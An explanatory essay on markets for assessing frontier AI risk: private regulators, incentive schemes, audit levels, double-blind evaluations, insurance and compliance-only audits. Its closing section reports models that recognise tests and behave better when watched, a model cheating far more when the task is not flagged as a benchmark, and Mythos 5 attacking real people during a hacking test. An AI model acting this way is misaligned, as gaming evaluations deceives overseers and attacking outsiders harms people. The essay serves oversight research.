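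Hadfield and Clark treat this as regulation by outcome, but it is quite different from counting crashes. If no terrorist uses a model to make a toxin this year, that may be because the red-teamers did excellent work or because no terrorist tried. The panel would therefore have to judge the quality of the tests instead. That could still be much better than letting each developer judge its own tester, but the licence would depend on expert opinion about methods until someone found a better measure.

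There is also limited evidence that competition between regulators produces better methods. Clark and Hadfield's most hopeful precedent is a scheme in which several countries accept the same private audit of a medical-device maker. The scheme was clearly popular with manufacturers, growing from 222 participants in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, but Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to say how well it worked. Their other precedent is legal services in England and Wales, where a public board has overseen competing regulators since a reform in 2007. New kinds of law business won about a third of the market within a few years, but the regulators changed little because solicitors would have had to retrain for a different profession to switch regulators.

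Frontier AI could have a similar problem because, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge, a field with two or three developers could hardly support several competing regulators. They also warn that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and that governments might not pay for proper oversight. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes after government inspectors repeatedly warned that oversight was inadequate.

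Soft law gives this scheme its sellers, but not its outcome targets or its licensing. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is too much, and the Seoul signatories set their own thresholds. A red-teamer that misses an obvious danger may lose customers, but in most places it doesn't need a licence that a government could revoke. Some governments have begun to license or designate private assessors, known as independent verification organisations. Without a government target in the self-driving example, the cheaper regulator would still win customers, but nobody would be checking whether those customers' cars crashed more often. The price competition that Clark and Hadfield want to use would then favour the cheapest report that customers accept.

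Clark and Hadfield suggest that voluntary industry efforts could be a precursor to government oversight. On that reading, today's market is an unfinished regulatory market, and its value depends largely on whether governments add that oversight.

### What to pay assessors for

Even a well-intentioned government could easily pay private regulators for the wrong thing. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two ways of paying them and finds that the more obvious one fails.

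In the model, each private regulator first chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality regulator invests in staff and tools, makes a net loss of 1 unit, and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A low-quality regulator invests nothing, breaks even, and catches no unsafe companies. AI companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding how to behave. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its regulator is high-quality. Safety takes money and time, so an unsafe company is more likely to launch first.

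The government wants every regulator to be high-quality but cannot tell high-quality regulators from low-quality ones. Paying them all the same fee would not help, because a low-quality regulator would still be 1 unit better off than a high-quality one.

An obvious answer is to pay a bounty for each unsafe company caught. Bova and colleagues compare this with what they call vigilant incentives, under which the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that missed unsafe conduct. These are the regulator's average profits under each scheme when the payment is 1.2 units:

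| How AI companies behave | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because it covers the case where good vetting changes what companies do. Under the bounty scheme, a high-quality regulator's clients behave safely because they expect to be caught otherwise, so the regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the 1 unit it invested. A low-quality regulator's clients behave recklessly, but it doesn't detect this and breaks even. Regulators therefore learn not to invest in quality.

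A larger bounty does not solve this. With a bounty of 1.2, a high-quality regulator loses money even when companies are always unsafe, because 0.6 × 1.2 − 1 = −0.28. With a bounty of 3, it makes a profit of 0.8. But once companies start behaving safely under high-quality regulators, those regulators have nobody to catch, and each loses 1 unit however large the bounty is.

Vigilant incentives reverse the result in the bottom row. The high-quality regulator's clients are safe, so it keeps the payment of 1.2 and makes 0.2 after subtracting the 1 unit it invested. The low-quality regulator's clients are unsafe, the government finds out, and the regulator has to return the payment. Investing is profitable as long as the payment is greater than the 1 unit it costs.

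The other two rows show this scheme's weaknesses. If companies are always safe, a regulator can stop vetting and keep the whole 1.2. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, even a good regulator will usually miss one and lose the payment. It keeps the money only 36% of the time, because the model squares the detection rate, as if the regulator had to catch both of two rival companies. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that copied their more successful peers. Under bounties, no regulator invested in the long run. Under vigilant incentives, many did, but some became complacent once companies were behaving well, and unsafe behaviour then returned.

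Vigilant incentives work only if the government can later discover what the regulators missed. The model assumes that it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers a miss with probability *d*. A low-quality regulator whose clients are unsafe then keeps an average of 1.2 × (1 − *d*), which is less than the high-quality regulator's 0.2 only if *d* is above 83%. A larger payment of 4 units lowers this threshold to 25%. But Bova and colleagues found that large payments also lead regulators to slow down companies when society would gain from faster development.

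How often a government would discover a private regulator's misses depends on the kind of harm. If a regulator approves a chatbot that any teenager can trick into explaining how to make a bomb, journalists will probably report it within weeks. If it approves a model that gives a terrorist slightly better advice about a pathogen, the government may never know. Vigilant incentives are therefore weakest for some of the dangers that worry governments most, unless a public body tests the same models. Bova and colleagues say that governments must be able to monitor AI companies independently, so they would need technical expertise even with private regulators in place.

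Today's market has no equivalent of vigilant incentives. METR charges developers nothing for its evaluations, and a commercial red-teamer normally keeps its fee regardless of what later happens to the product. Reputation may partly substitute for these incentives if customers leave a tester that missed something serious. But Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation for exposing unsafe companies can act as a hidden bounty. A red-teamer that wins contracts by advertising its discoveries has little to advertise when its clients' systems are sound.

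The model supports private regulators over public ones less than it first seems to. Bova and colleagues assumed that a government regulator would have the same detection rate as a good private one, and found that the government regulator prevented more unsafe behaviour. The private market did better overall because private regulators stopped investing where vetting did not deter anyone, which left companies free to move fast when the risk was low. The model does not test whether competition leads to better detection methods, the main benefit Clark and Hadfield hope for.

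Bova and colleagues propose that once a regulatory market exists, private regulators could enforce voluntary agreements among companies. This would make the agreements more credible because companies would be more likely to be caught breaking them. The agreements would still tend to ignore harm to outsiders, so the government would have to set targets for that harm.

### Four levels of assurance

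A government or customer also needs to know how much an assessment could have found. A report of no problems is much stronger evidence from an auditor who spent a year inside the company than from one who had three weeks and ordinary access to the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show such differences. Many of these researchers work for organisations that carry out or promote assessments of this kind, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for deeper audits.

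| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, training-log samples, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in parts not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
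| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

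Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, they thought level 1 was already achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible during 2027 if large investments began soon, but were very unsure about the dates and costs.

The higher levels are meant to catch errors that come from examining only part of a company. An auditor might find that a developer's public chatbot is well protected, while the developer's staff use a version with fewer safeguards and more powerful tools. Or the developer might loosen the chatbot's filter the day after the auditor tests it. In either case, the report would accurately describe what the auditor saw but be misleading about the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit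 findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change.

The levels describe how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is. A level 3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. The example conclusions that Brundage and colleagues give for each level also shift from danger towards compliance. At level 1, the auditor finds no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor reproduces the company's own tests and confirms that it followed its release procedure. At levels 3 and 4, the auditor confirms that there were no large undisclosed training runs and that the company kept to agreed restrictions.

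The deeper audits in these examples thus give stronger proof of compliance, but none gives a probability of harm. Such proof may still be essential to measuring risk, because an estimate is worthless if the company tested one model and released another. However, moving from level 1 to level 4 does not in itself provide a method for estimating risk.

### A test that hid both the questions and the model

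Outside testers and developers both have secrets to protect. If a tester sends its questions to a developer's model in the usual way, the developer could see them and train its next model on them, even by accident. If the developer hands over the model's weights instead, it risks losing a very expensive asset. In August 2026, Google, AVERI and several partners announced that they had tested a commercial Gemini model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the aim to stopping a student from seeing the exam paper in advance.

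*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The chips also produce a signed fingerprint of the software they are running. Before uploading anything, each side can compare this fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to, and refuse to continue if they differ.

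This is not enough if each side also has secret code. A tester cannot approve a program it is not allowed to read, because the program might copy the questions and send them out. The designers therefore let each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only basic operations from an approved list, such as addition. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the recipients they agreed on, and shuts down.

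AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, a non-profit, provided the software that coordinated both tests.

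Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the design. Gemini depended on some proprietary Google code that would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all the code or restrict all of it to the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint, because the process requires private keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the report meant to prove what the enclave was running.

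An enclave is designed to protect its users from the company that owns the computer, and the protection should hold unless that company colludes with the chip's manufacturer. Google owned both the cloud computers and the model being tested, so AVERI had to place some trust in the company it was hiding the test prompts from. Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that Google cannot see the prompts. There is no sign that it did, but AVERI could not have fully verified this itself.

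According to MINT, AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, so the public did not learn how safe Gemini was. The model was also an easy choice because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest in its family, had been on general release for about a year, and fitted on a single chip. The next step, according to Trask and colleagues, is to test the largest models this way, which would require many chips working together.

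Even so, the pilot is good evidence that voluntary work can improve testing. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used public materials in place of real secrets. The model was GPT-2, then five years old, and the test had five questions. Two years later, the same approach worked with a commercial model and real private questions. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was now the time people spent on legal agreements and code review, which should fall with practice. Testers could also reuse hidden questions on later models to see whether safety was improving, though hiding a question does not make it a good predictor of harm.

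It is weaker evidence for competition between sellers. Google contributed engineers, computers and a model, but no buyer chose this method over a rival's because it measured risk better. OpenMined credits a philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, with supporting the work from early prototypes onwards, and AVERI took no payment for its part. One of the two testers was a government institute, which also counts against Hadfield and Clark's claim that inventing regulatory technology is "just not what the public sector is good at".

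### Insurance and the price of a wrong estimate

Insurers have a stronger commercial reason to measure risk accurately than other assessors in this market, because their income depends more directly on how much harm occurs. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay the claims, and one that overestimates it charges too much and loses customers to a rival. A red-teamer that underestimates the same danger usually keeps its fee, and a certification body can go on issuing certificates.

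The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up, is trying to build on this link. It developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and combines certification against it with insurance for losses the agents cause. In principle, claims should improve the standard. If certified customer-service agents keep promising refunds they should not, the insurer will see the pattern in its claims and can add a test for it.

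With enough customers, an insurer could also find out whether certification works. Suppose it covers 500 companies with certified agents and 500 similar companies whose agents are not certified. If 20 of the certified companies (4%) and 40 of the others (8%) make a claim in a year, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance alone. This comparison would be much better evidence of whether certification works than the number of controls in the standard, provided the certified companies were not already more careful.

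The link weakens if the people who write the standard do not bear the losses. A company that earns a fee for each certificate or a commission on each policy, while another insurer pays the claims, still has a reason to certify leniently. It would suffer eventually, when the insurer saw the losses and raised its prices or withdrew, but it might sell many certificates first.

Some established insurers have instead asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies. An exclusion shows that an insurer does not want to cover a risk at the price it could charge, but not that the risk is high, since the insurer may be unable to estimate it. Exclusions could help specialist insurers by creating demand for separate AI policies, and these insurers would need to examine each customer's system. But if companies go without cover, no insurer will have a financial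 reason to examine their systems.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject the insurers' requests quickly. They also propose that governments require the frontier developers they buy from to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. This requirement would give insurers a reason to assess the companies whose mistakes could be the most serious, but it would also force insurers to price disasters that have never happened.

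The lack of loss data is the main objection to relying on insurance here. If 20 frontier developers each had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a $10 billion disaster, the fair premium, ignoring overheads, would be $10 million a year each. A careless insurer that put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would charge $1 million. After five years, the probability that none of the 20 has caused a disaster is about 90% if the higher estimate is right and 99% if the lower one is. The careless insurer would therefore probably have five profitable years and win most of the customers, while its more accurate rival would look overpriced.

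An observer would learn almost nothing from those five quiet years. If they had started out thinking the two estimates equally likely, they would still give the higher one a probability of about 48%. The insurer that sold 1,000 policies for ordinary AI agents learned far more in one year, because its customers made dozens of claims.

Insurers also limit how much they will pay. If each developer's policy stops at $100 million, the insurer covers only 1% of a $10 billion disaster, and the developer, its victims or the state must bear the rest. The fair premium falls to $100,000 a year, and an insurer is unlikely to spend $1 million on a level 2 audit of a customer that pays that little.

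An insurer with no past claims to use can try to price a rare disaster from test results, near misses and expert judgement. It would then have good reason to pay for better tests, which supports the view that markets build the capacity to measure risk. But its premium would depend on those tests being accurate, and decades could pass before a claim showed whether they were.

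## The case that the market sells evidence of compliance

A company that buys a red-team report to satisfy a customer has what it needs once the customer accepts the report, even if the testers missed most of the dangers. An insurer, by contrast, may eventually have to pay for underestimating a danger. On this view, the market mainly sells proof that companies followed a procedure, and courts, regulators and the companies themselves may come to mistake the procedure for safety. The evidence comes largely from employment law, accounting and forensic science, where people were interpreting vague duties long before AI companies made any pledges.

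### When a procedure becomes the duty

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman described how this happened to US civil rights law. She called the process legal endogeneity because the organisations that a law regulates end up defining what it means.

Congress banned job discrimination by race and sex in 1964 but did not spell out what a fair employer has to do. To work that out, employers relied on personnel managers and lawyers, who recommended things they knew how to build, such as grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Other employers copied these procedures until they looked like ordinary good management. When employees sued, employers pointed to the procedures. Judges began to treat their existence as a sign that the employer had obeyed the law, which meant that employers had helped set the standard they were judged by.

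In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues checked the last step against 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures over that period, and were most likely to defer when they had to rule on something they could not observe. A judge can rarely see whether a manager denied someone a promotion out of prejudice, but can see that the company has a grievance procedure.

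This study measured how judges reasoned, not how much employers discriminated, and the judges' growing trust would be reasonable if the procedures worked. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, concludes that turning a legal duty into a management routine often holds back equality at work because of commercial and legal pressures, though not always.

Both "conduct red-teaming" and "manage AI risk" are vague enough to go through the same steps:

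| Step | "Conduct red-teaming" | "Manage AI risk" |
|---|---|---|
| A vague duty | Nobody specifies how hard to attack, or what result should stop a launch | Each company decides how much risk is too much |
| Professionals interpret it | Security engineers and outside vendors choose a set of attacks | Compliance officers, lawyers and consultants draw up a list of tasks |
| A visible procedure | A dated report with an attack success rate | A list of risks, a committee, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
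| It spreads as best practice | Large customers ask every supplier for a similar report | Questionnaires and software templates repeat the same items |
| Courts or regulators defer | A judge accepts the report as proof of reasonable care | A regulator accepts the certificate as proof that the company controls its risks |

The first four rows already describe much of the market, but the last is still mostly a prediction for courts. European regulators have gone further by letting companies use the EU's code to show that they comply with the AI Act. This differs from Edelman's account because the Commission offered that benefit openly from the start, and because the code requires an estimate of harm as well as a procedure. Legal scholars have found a closer parallel in privacy law.

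If AI cases reach the courts, conditions will favor deference. Edelman thought deference was most likely where a law is ambiguous, its results are hard to measure, and professionals interpret it for the people who must obey it. A judge could easily confirm that a developer hired red-teamers for two weeks before a launch, but would need a second, better red team to find out what they missed.

Even a vague procedure can be useful inside a company, provided some possible result would justify delaying a launch. Suppose a safety engineer thinks a chatbot is not ready. If a red-team report is compulsory, she can refuse to sign and point to the 120 attacks that succeeded, instead of relying on her opinion alone. A manager who overrules her then leaves a record that a victim's lawyer could later obtain. But if the company's policy requires only that a report exist, whatever its contents, the manager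 can reply that the company has complied.

### Organisations that are easy to audit

Companies may also change their safety work to suit the people who will check it. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), developed this idea from the growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. His book *The Audit Society* points out that auditing had spread from accounts to hospitals, teaching and environmental policy. Governments were increasingly supervising organisations through regulators and the organisations' own internal controls. According to LSE, Power found that organisations were adopting numerical performance measures to make themselves "auditable".

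A red team could easily change in this way. A skilled tester who spends a week following hunches may discover a new kind of failure, but she leaves a messy record, and an auditor cannot tell from it how well she worked. A script that runs 500 known attacks leaves 500 dated entries, so a manager preparing for an audit has good reason to pay for the script and cut the tester's hours. The company can rerun the script on every new version and compare the results, but it would lose the person most likely to find a danger nobody has listed yet.

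Critics asked how these effects last when so many people complain about them. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers with a theory of the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an auditor trace a claim back to its evidence. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* sets out the full theory, in which producing such records day after day shapes the habits of the people who do it. On this account, the effects can last at an AI company without anyone being cynical. An engineer who has filled in the same risk form for three years may sincerely think of a completed form as a managed risk. Power's theory is about organisations in general, so it suggests what to look for in AI companies but doesn't show how common it is.

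*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) raises similar worries about AI audits. As a warning from finance, it cites Wirecard, a German payments company that passed several audits while committing fraud that journalists eventually exposed. The case shows that a company can learn what its auditors look for and supply it, even in a profession with far older and stricter standards than AI testing. One scandal can't show how often audits fail, however, and the frauds that auditors prevent don't make the news.

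### What a buyer can check

The economics of testing could produce the same result even if courts and auditors played no part. Someone buying a red-team exercise can compare prices and delivery times and ask whether customers will accept the report. The buyer cannot count the dangers the testers missed, because finding them would take a better test. Economists call this kind of product a credence good, meaning the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it.

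Suppose a company's AI agent has 50 serious weaknesses, though nobody knows the number. Two vendors offer to test it, and the company would fix any weakness either vendor found.

| | Quick vendor | Thorough vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Time | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Do customers accept the report? | Yes | Yes |
| Weaknesses found and fixed | 10 | 35 |
| Weaknesses left | 40 | 15 |

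When the company chooses a vendor, it can see only the top three rows. The quick vendor wins on two and ties on the third. After the test, the company knows that the vendor found ten weaknesses, but not whether there were 11 to find or 50. Customers may prefer the quick vendor's report, because ten problems, all fixed, sounds better than 35. If enough companies choose this way, the thorough vendor will have to shorten its tests or close.

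The company could learn more by hiring both vendors and comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next. If the thorough vendor finds seven of the quick vendor's ten weaknesses, it seems to catch about 70% of what is there. Its 35 findings would then be about 70% of the total, which puts the total at about 50 (35 ÷ 0.7). The two vendors have found 38 different weaknesses between them, so about 12 would remain unfound. This is a modest measurement of risk, and the estimate would be too low if both vendors missed the same subtle weaknesses, as they probably would if they used similar attacks. Hiring both vendors also costs $160,000, four times the price of the report that customers already accept.

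A vendor that queries a system can find failures, but even a thorough one cannot promise that none remain. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave unless the tester makes further assumptions about it. An honest vendor must therefore sell a qualified finding, while a less scrupulous one can let the customer read "we found no serious problems" as "there are none".

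Buyers do not always choose the cheaper test. The energy supplier would notice fraudulent refunds and might look for a better vendor. A large bank may employ engineers who can judge a red team's methods, and a vendor with many such clients has a reputation to protect. The two-vendor problem is most serious when failures are rare, appear years later or harm someone other than the buyer. Many of the dangers named in the 2023 pledges are of this kind.

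### Five DNA audits

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) shows how an audit can satisfy a standard without serving its purpose. It examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which American crime laboratories use to interpret complex DNA samples, often mixtures from several people. An analyst enters the sample, a suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software then calculates how many times more probable the DNA result would be if the suspect had contributed than if a stranger had, and a jury may hear that number. By March 2025, laboratories had used STRmix, one of the two leading programs, in more than 690,000 cases, according to its makers.

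Each laboratory has to test the software before using it on real cases. ASB 018, a national standard published in 2020, covers these tests. It is meant to help laboratories find the software's limits, so they know which samples not to use it on. A laboratory might learn that the program handles mixtures from three people well but is unreliable on faint mixtures from five.

Jin and colleagues found five audit reports in a public repository, all on STRmix and totaling more than 280 pages. They treated every action that followed the word "shall" in the standard as a requirement, gave ambiguous requirements the most lenient reading, and searched each report for a passage that would satisfy them. All five audits passed. The researchers then worked out the standard's aims from its text and an official factsheet, and compared these aims with what the laboratories had done.

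None of the five laboratories used the failures it observed to rule out any type of sample. The Maryland State Police found that the software wrongly linked people to a sample in up to 1.3% of tests and missed true contributors in up to 16%. They concluded that the software had performed "as expected". They had not said beforehand what error rate would be too high, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure. New York City's laboratory described some false matches as "not unexpected" and relied on trained analysts to notice certain errors, but did not test whether analysts would.

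The standard's wording made this possible. Laboratories must "address" the software's accuracy and, under a separate item, evaluate the inputs that analysts choose, but they can do both without measuring how much a bad choice reduces accuracy. Maryland and Palm Beach County gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst on a real case would not know. This matters because New York's analysts guessed too low on 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software then missed some of the contributors. Laboratories must also do "sufficient" studies, but the standard sets no minimum. To check that repeated runs gave consistent answers, Maryland used one sample and New York used eight.

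Laboratories had completed three of the five audits before the standard existed, and a fourth report does not mention it. These laboratories could have claimed compliance without changing their practices, and so gained a credential for work they had already done. Jin and colleagues connect this to audit washing, in which a weak or narrow audit makes an inadequate system look trustworthy.

The study probably shows the worst that the standard allows rather than what usually happens. A strict assessor might have failed some of the audits that the researchers passed, and only Maryland's report claimed to comply. The study also examined only five reports, when about 100 probably exist. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, which gives them unusual knowledge of the audits and perhaps a stake in the argument. None of this weakens the narrower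 finding that the standard's wording lets an audit pass without setting any limits.

Courts have used such audits both to admit evidence and to exclude it. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the judge counted the software's compliance with official standards in favour of admitting its results, which is close to the deference that Edelman described. But in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory's own tests had covered. The procedure protected these defendants because the laboratories had set limits that a judge could compare with the sample, and the five published reports had no such limits.

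### From DNA software to AI models

Much of the language in AI pledges is just as loose. The Seoul signatories promised to "consider" outside evaluations "as appropriate", which a company could do with little effort. Researchers have made similar complaints about New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software. For frontier models, Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may raise public trust on false grounds and let a developer look careful without investing much in safety. The outside audits they knew of in early 2024 had mostly let testers only send queries and read the answers, and they fear that regulators will accept such limited access as normal. Casper and colleagues did not measure how much trust any audit had created, and several of them worked for Apollo Research, which would benefit from rules requiring deeper audits.

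Shallow tests have sometimes reduced harm. In the Gender Shades study, which Hartmann and colleagues describe, researchers tested how well the ordinary commercial versions of facial recognition products worked for different groups. They found a problem that NIST's regular tests had missed because those tests did not measure such differences. Several of the products later improved for Black women. But no company had hired the researchers, so the study is better evidence for testing than for the market in tests.

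A safety procedure is useful, rather than symbolic, only if its result depends on how dangerous the system is. If a company would receive the same certificate for a safe system and a dangerous one, the certificate provides no evidence of safety, however much work went into it. A buyer or regulator could start by asking how often a test had delayed a launch, restricted a product's use or led to a repair. If a company's tests have never had any of these effects, the procedure may be symbolic, or the products may have been safe.

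Planting faults would help tell these apart. Governments check airport screeners by sending people through with fake weapons, and a company could hide ten known weaknesses in a copy of its AI agent before the red team tested it. If the quick vendor found two and the thorough one found seven, the buyer would have a reason to pay more. The company could also see whether its managers, unaware that the weaknesses were planted, held back the launch. If they approved it anyway, the report was symbolic, even if the testers did their job well. The method is seriously limited because people can plant only the kinds of weakness they already know about.

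## The case that current tests miss much of the risk, whoever pays

Planting faults can show whether a red team is good at finding them. But even an excellent red team with no financial stake in the result might measure its target badly, or measure it well and leave out most of the harm. For example, it might misjudge how often fraudsters can talk the energy supplier's chatbot into a refund. Or it might get that figure right but never test how often the chatbot misleads customers who depend on ventilators. More refund trials would improve the refund figure, but they wouldn't show how often the chatbot misleads those customers.

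### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to get an improper refund from a chatbot, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At that rate, a million similar attempts would produce about 10,000 improper refunds. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that.

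As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. That is feasible if a program can send the prompts and grade the answers, but not if each trial needs a biologist in a laboratory.

The trials must also be independent, and often they are not. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten basic tricks, each reworded 30 times, and the chatbot reacts the same way to every rewording. The tester has effectively run only ten trials, and the upper limit rises to about 26%. A customer who reads only that the chatbot passed 300 attacks cannot tell whether those attacks were independent.

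### A 99% filter that is usually wrong

Now suppose a guardrail catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests. Both figures sound excellent, but the share of its alarms that are correct also depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests break down like this:

| | Attacks | Ordinary requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
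| Let through | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, so about 1% of the filter's alarms are correct. A vendor's test could easily make the filter look much more reliable. In a test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 ordinary requests, the same filter would raise 1,000 alarms, and 990 of them would be correct.

A security team that dismisses about 100 false alarms for every real attack will probably stop checking alarms closely. To make even half of the alarms correct, the vendor would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.01%. A buyer therefore needs to know the false-positive rate very precisely and to estimate how common attacks will be on its own system.

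The 99% catch rate can also be misleading because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 100 different attempts has a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. The customer could reduce this risk by locking an account after a few alarms, but with so many false alarms, it would also lock out many of its own ordinary users.

### Test cases that differ from use

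A vendor can also mislead a buyer without cheating, by choosing convenient test cases. Suppose the chatbot mishandles 1% of refund requests and 10% of questions about disconnection. If the vendor's test is 90% refund requests and 10% questions about disconnection, the vendor will report a failure rate of 1.9%. If the energy supplier's traffic is split evenly between the two, the chatbot will fail 5.5% of the time in use.

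Vendors have ordinary reasons to prefer the refund cases. A program can check whether the chatbot paid out, but a person may have to judge whether an answer about disconnection was dangerously incomplete. Vendors also want one set of tests they can sell to many customers. Filter designers have usually seen the best-known attacks, so a test built from those attacks may mostly check whether the filter stops what its designers already planned for.

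If the vendor reports each category separately, a buyer can correct for the mix by weighting each category's failure rate by that category's share of real traffic. But this can't help with a category the vendor never tested. The buyer also can't tell much about the cases from the name of the service, because people use words such as "red teaming" and "auditing" for very different activities, as a speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* pointed out.

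Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, have the same weakness. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that they are poorly suited to judging how safe a system is in real use, but developers still rely on them in deployment criteria and marketing.

### Models that recognise tests

The statistics above assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. This assumption is increasingly doubtful for frontier models because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, which can change how it behaves. A model that behaves well only when it detects a likely test could pass a million trials and still misbehave for customers, so extra trials would only make the tester more confident in an inaccurate estimate of how it behaves in use.

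*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model could wonder about this and still act as it would have anyway, so the figure does not measure how often the model misbehaves when nobody is testing it.

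Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal state to check how often the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. They found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But cheema, who writes on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how much to discount a good test result.

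A small experiment suggests that tests may greatly understate a model's misbehaviour when the model can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. An auditor whose test was as easy to recognise would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating nearly fivefold. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

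Professional evaluators have already had to discount their own results. Apollo Research tested two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no egregious misalignment. But Apollo drew little from this because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. AISI found that neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor Claude Mythos Preview spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the evaluation.

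Bad test results are harder to dismiss. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. They found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

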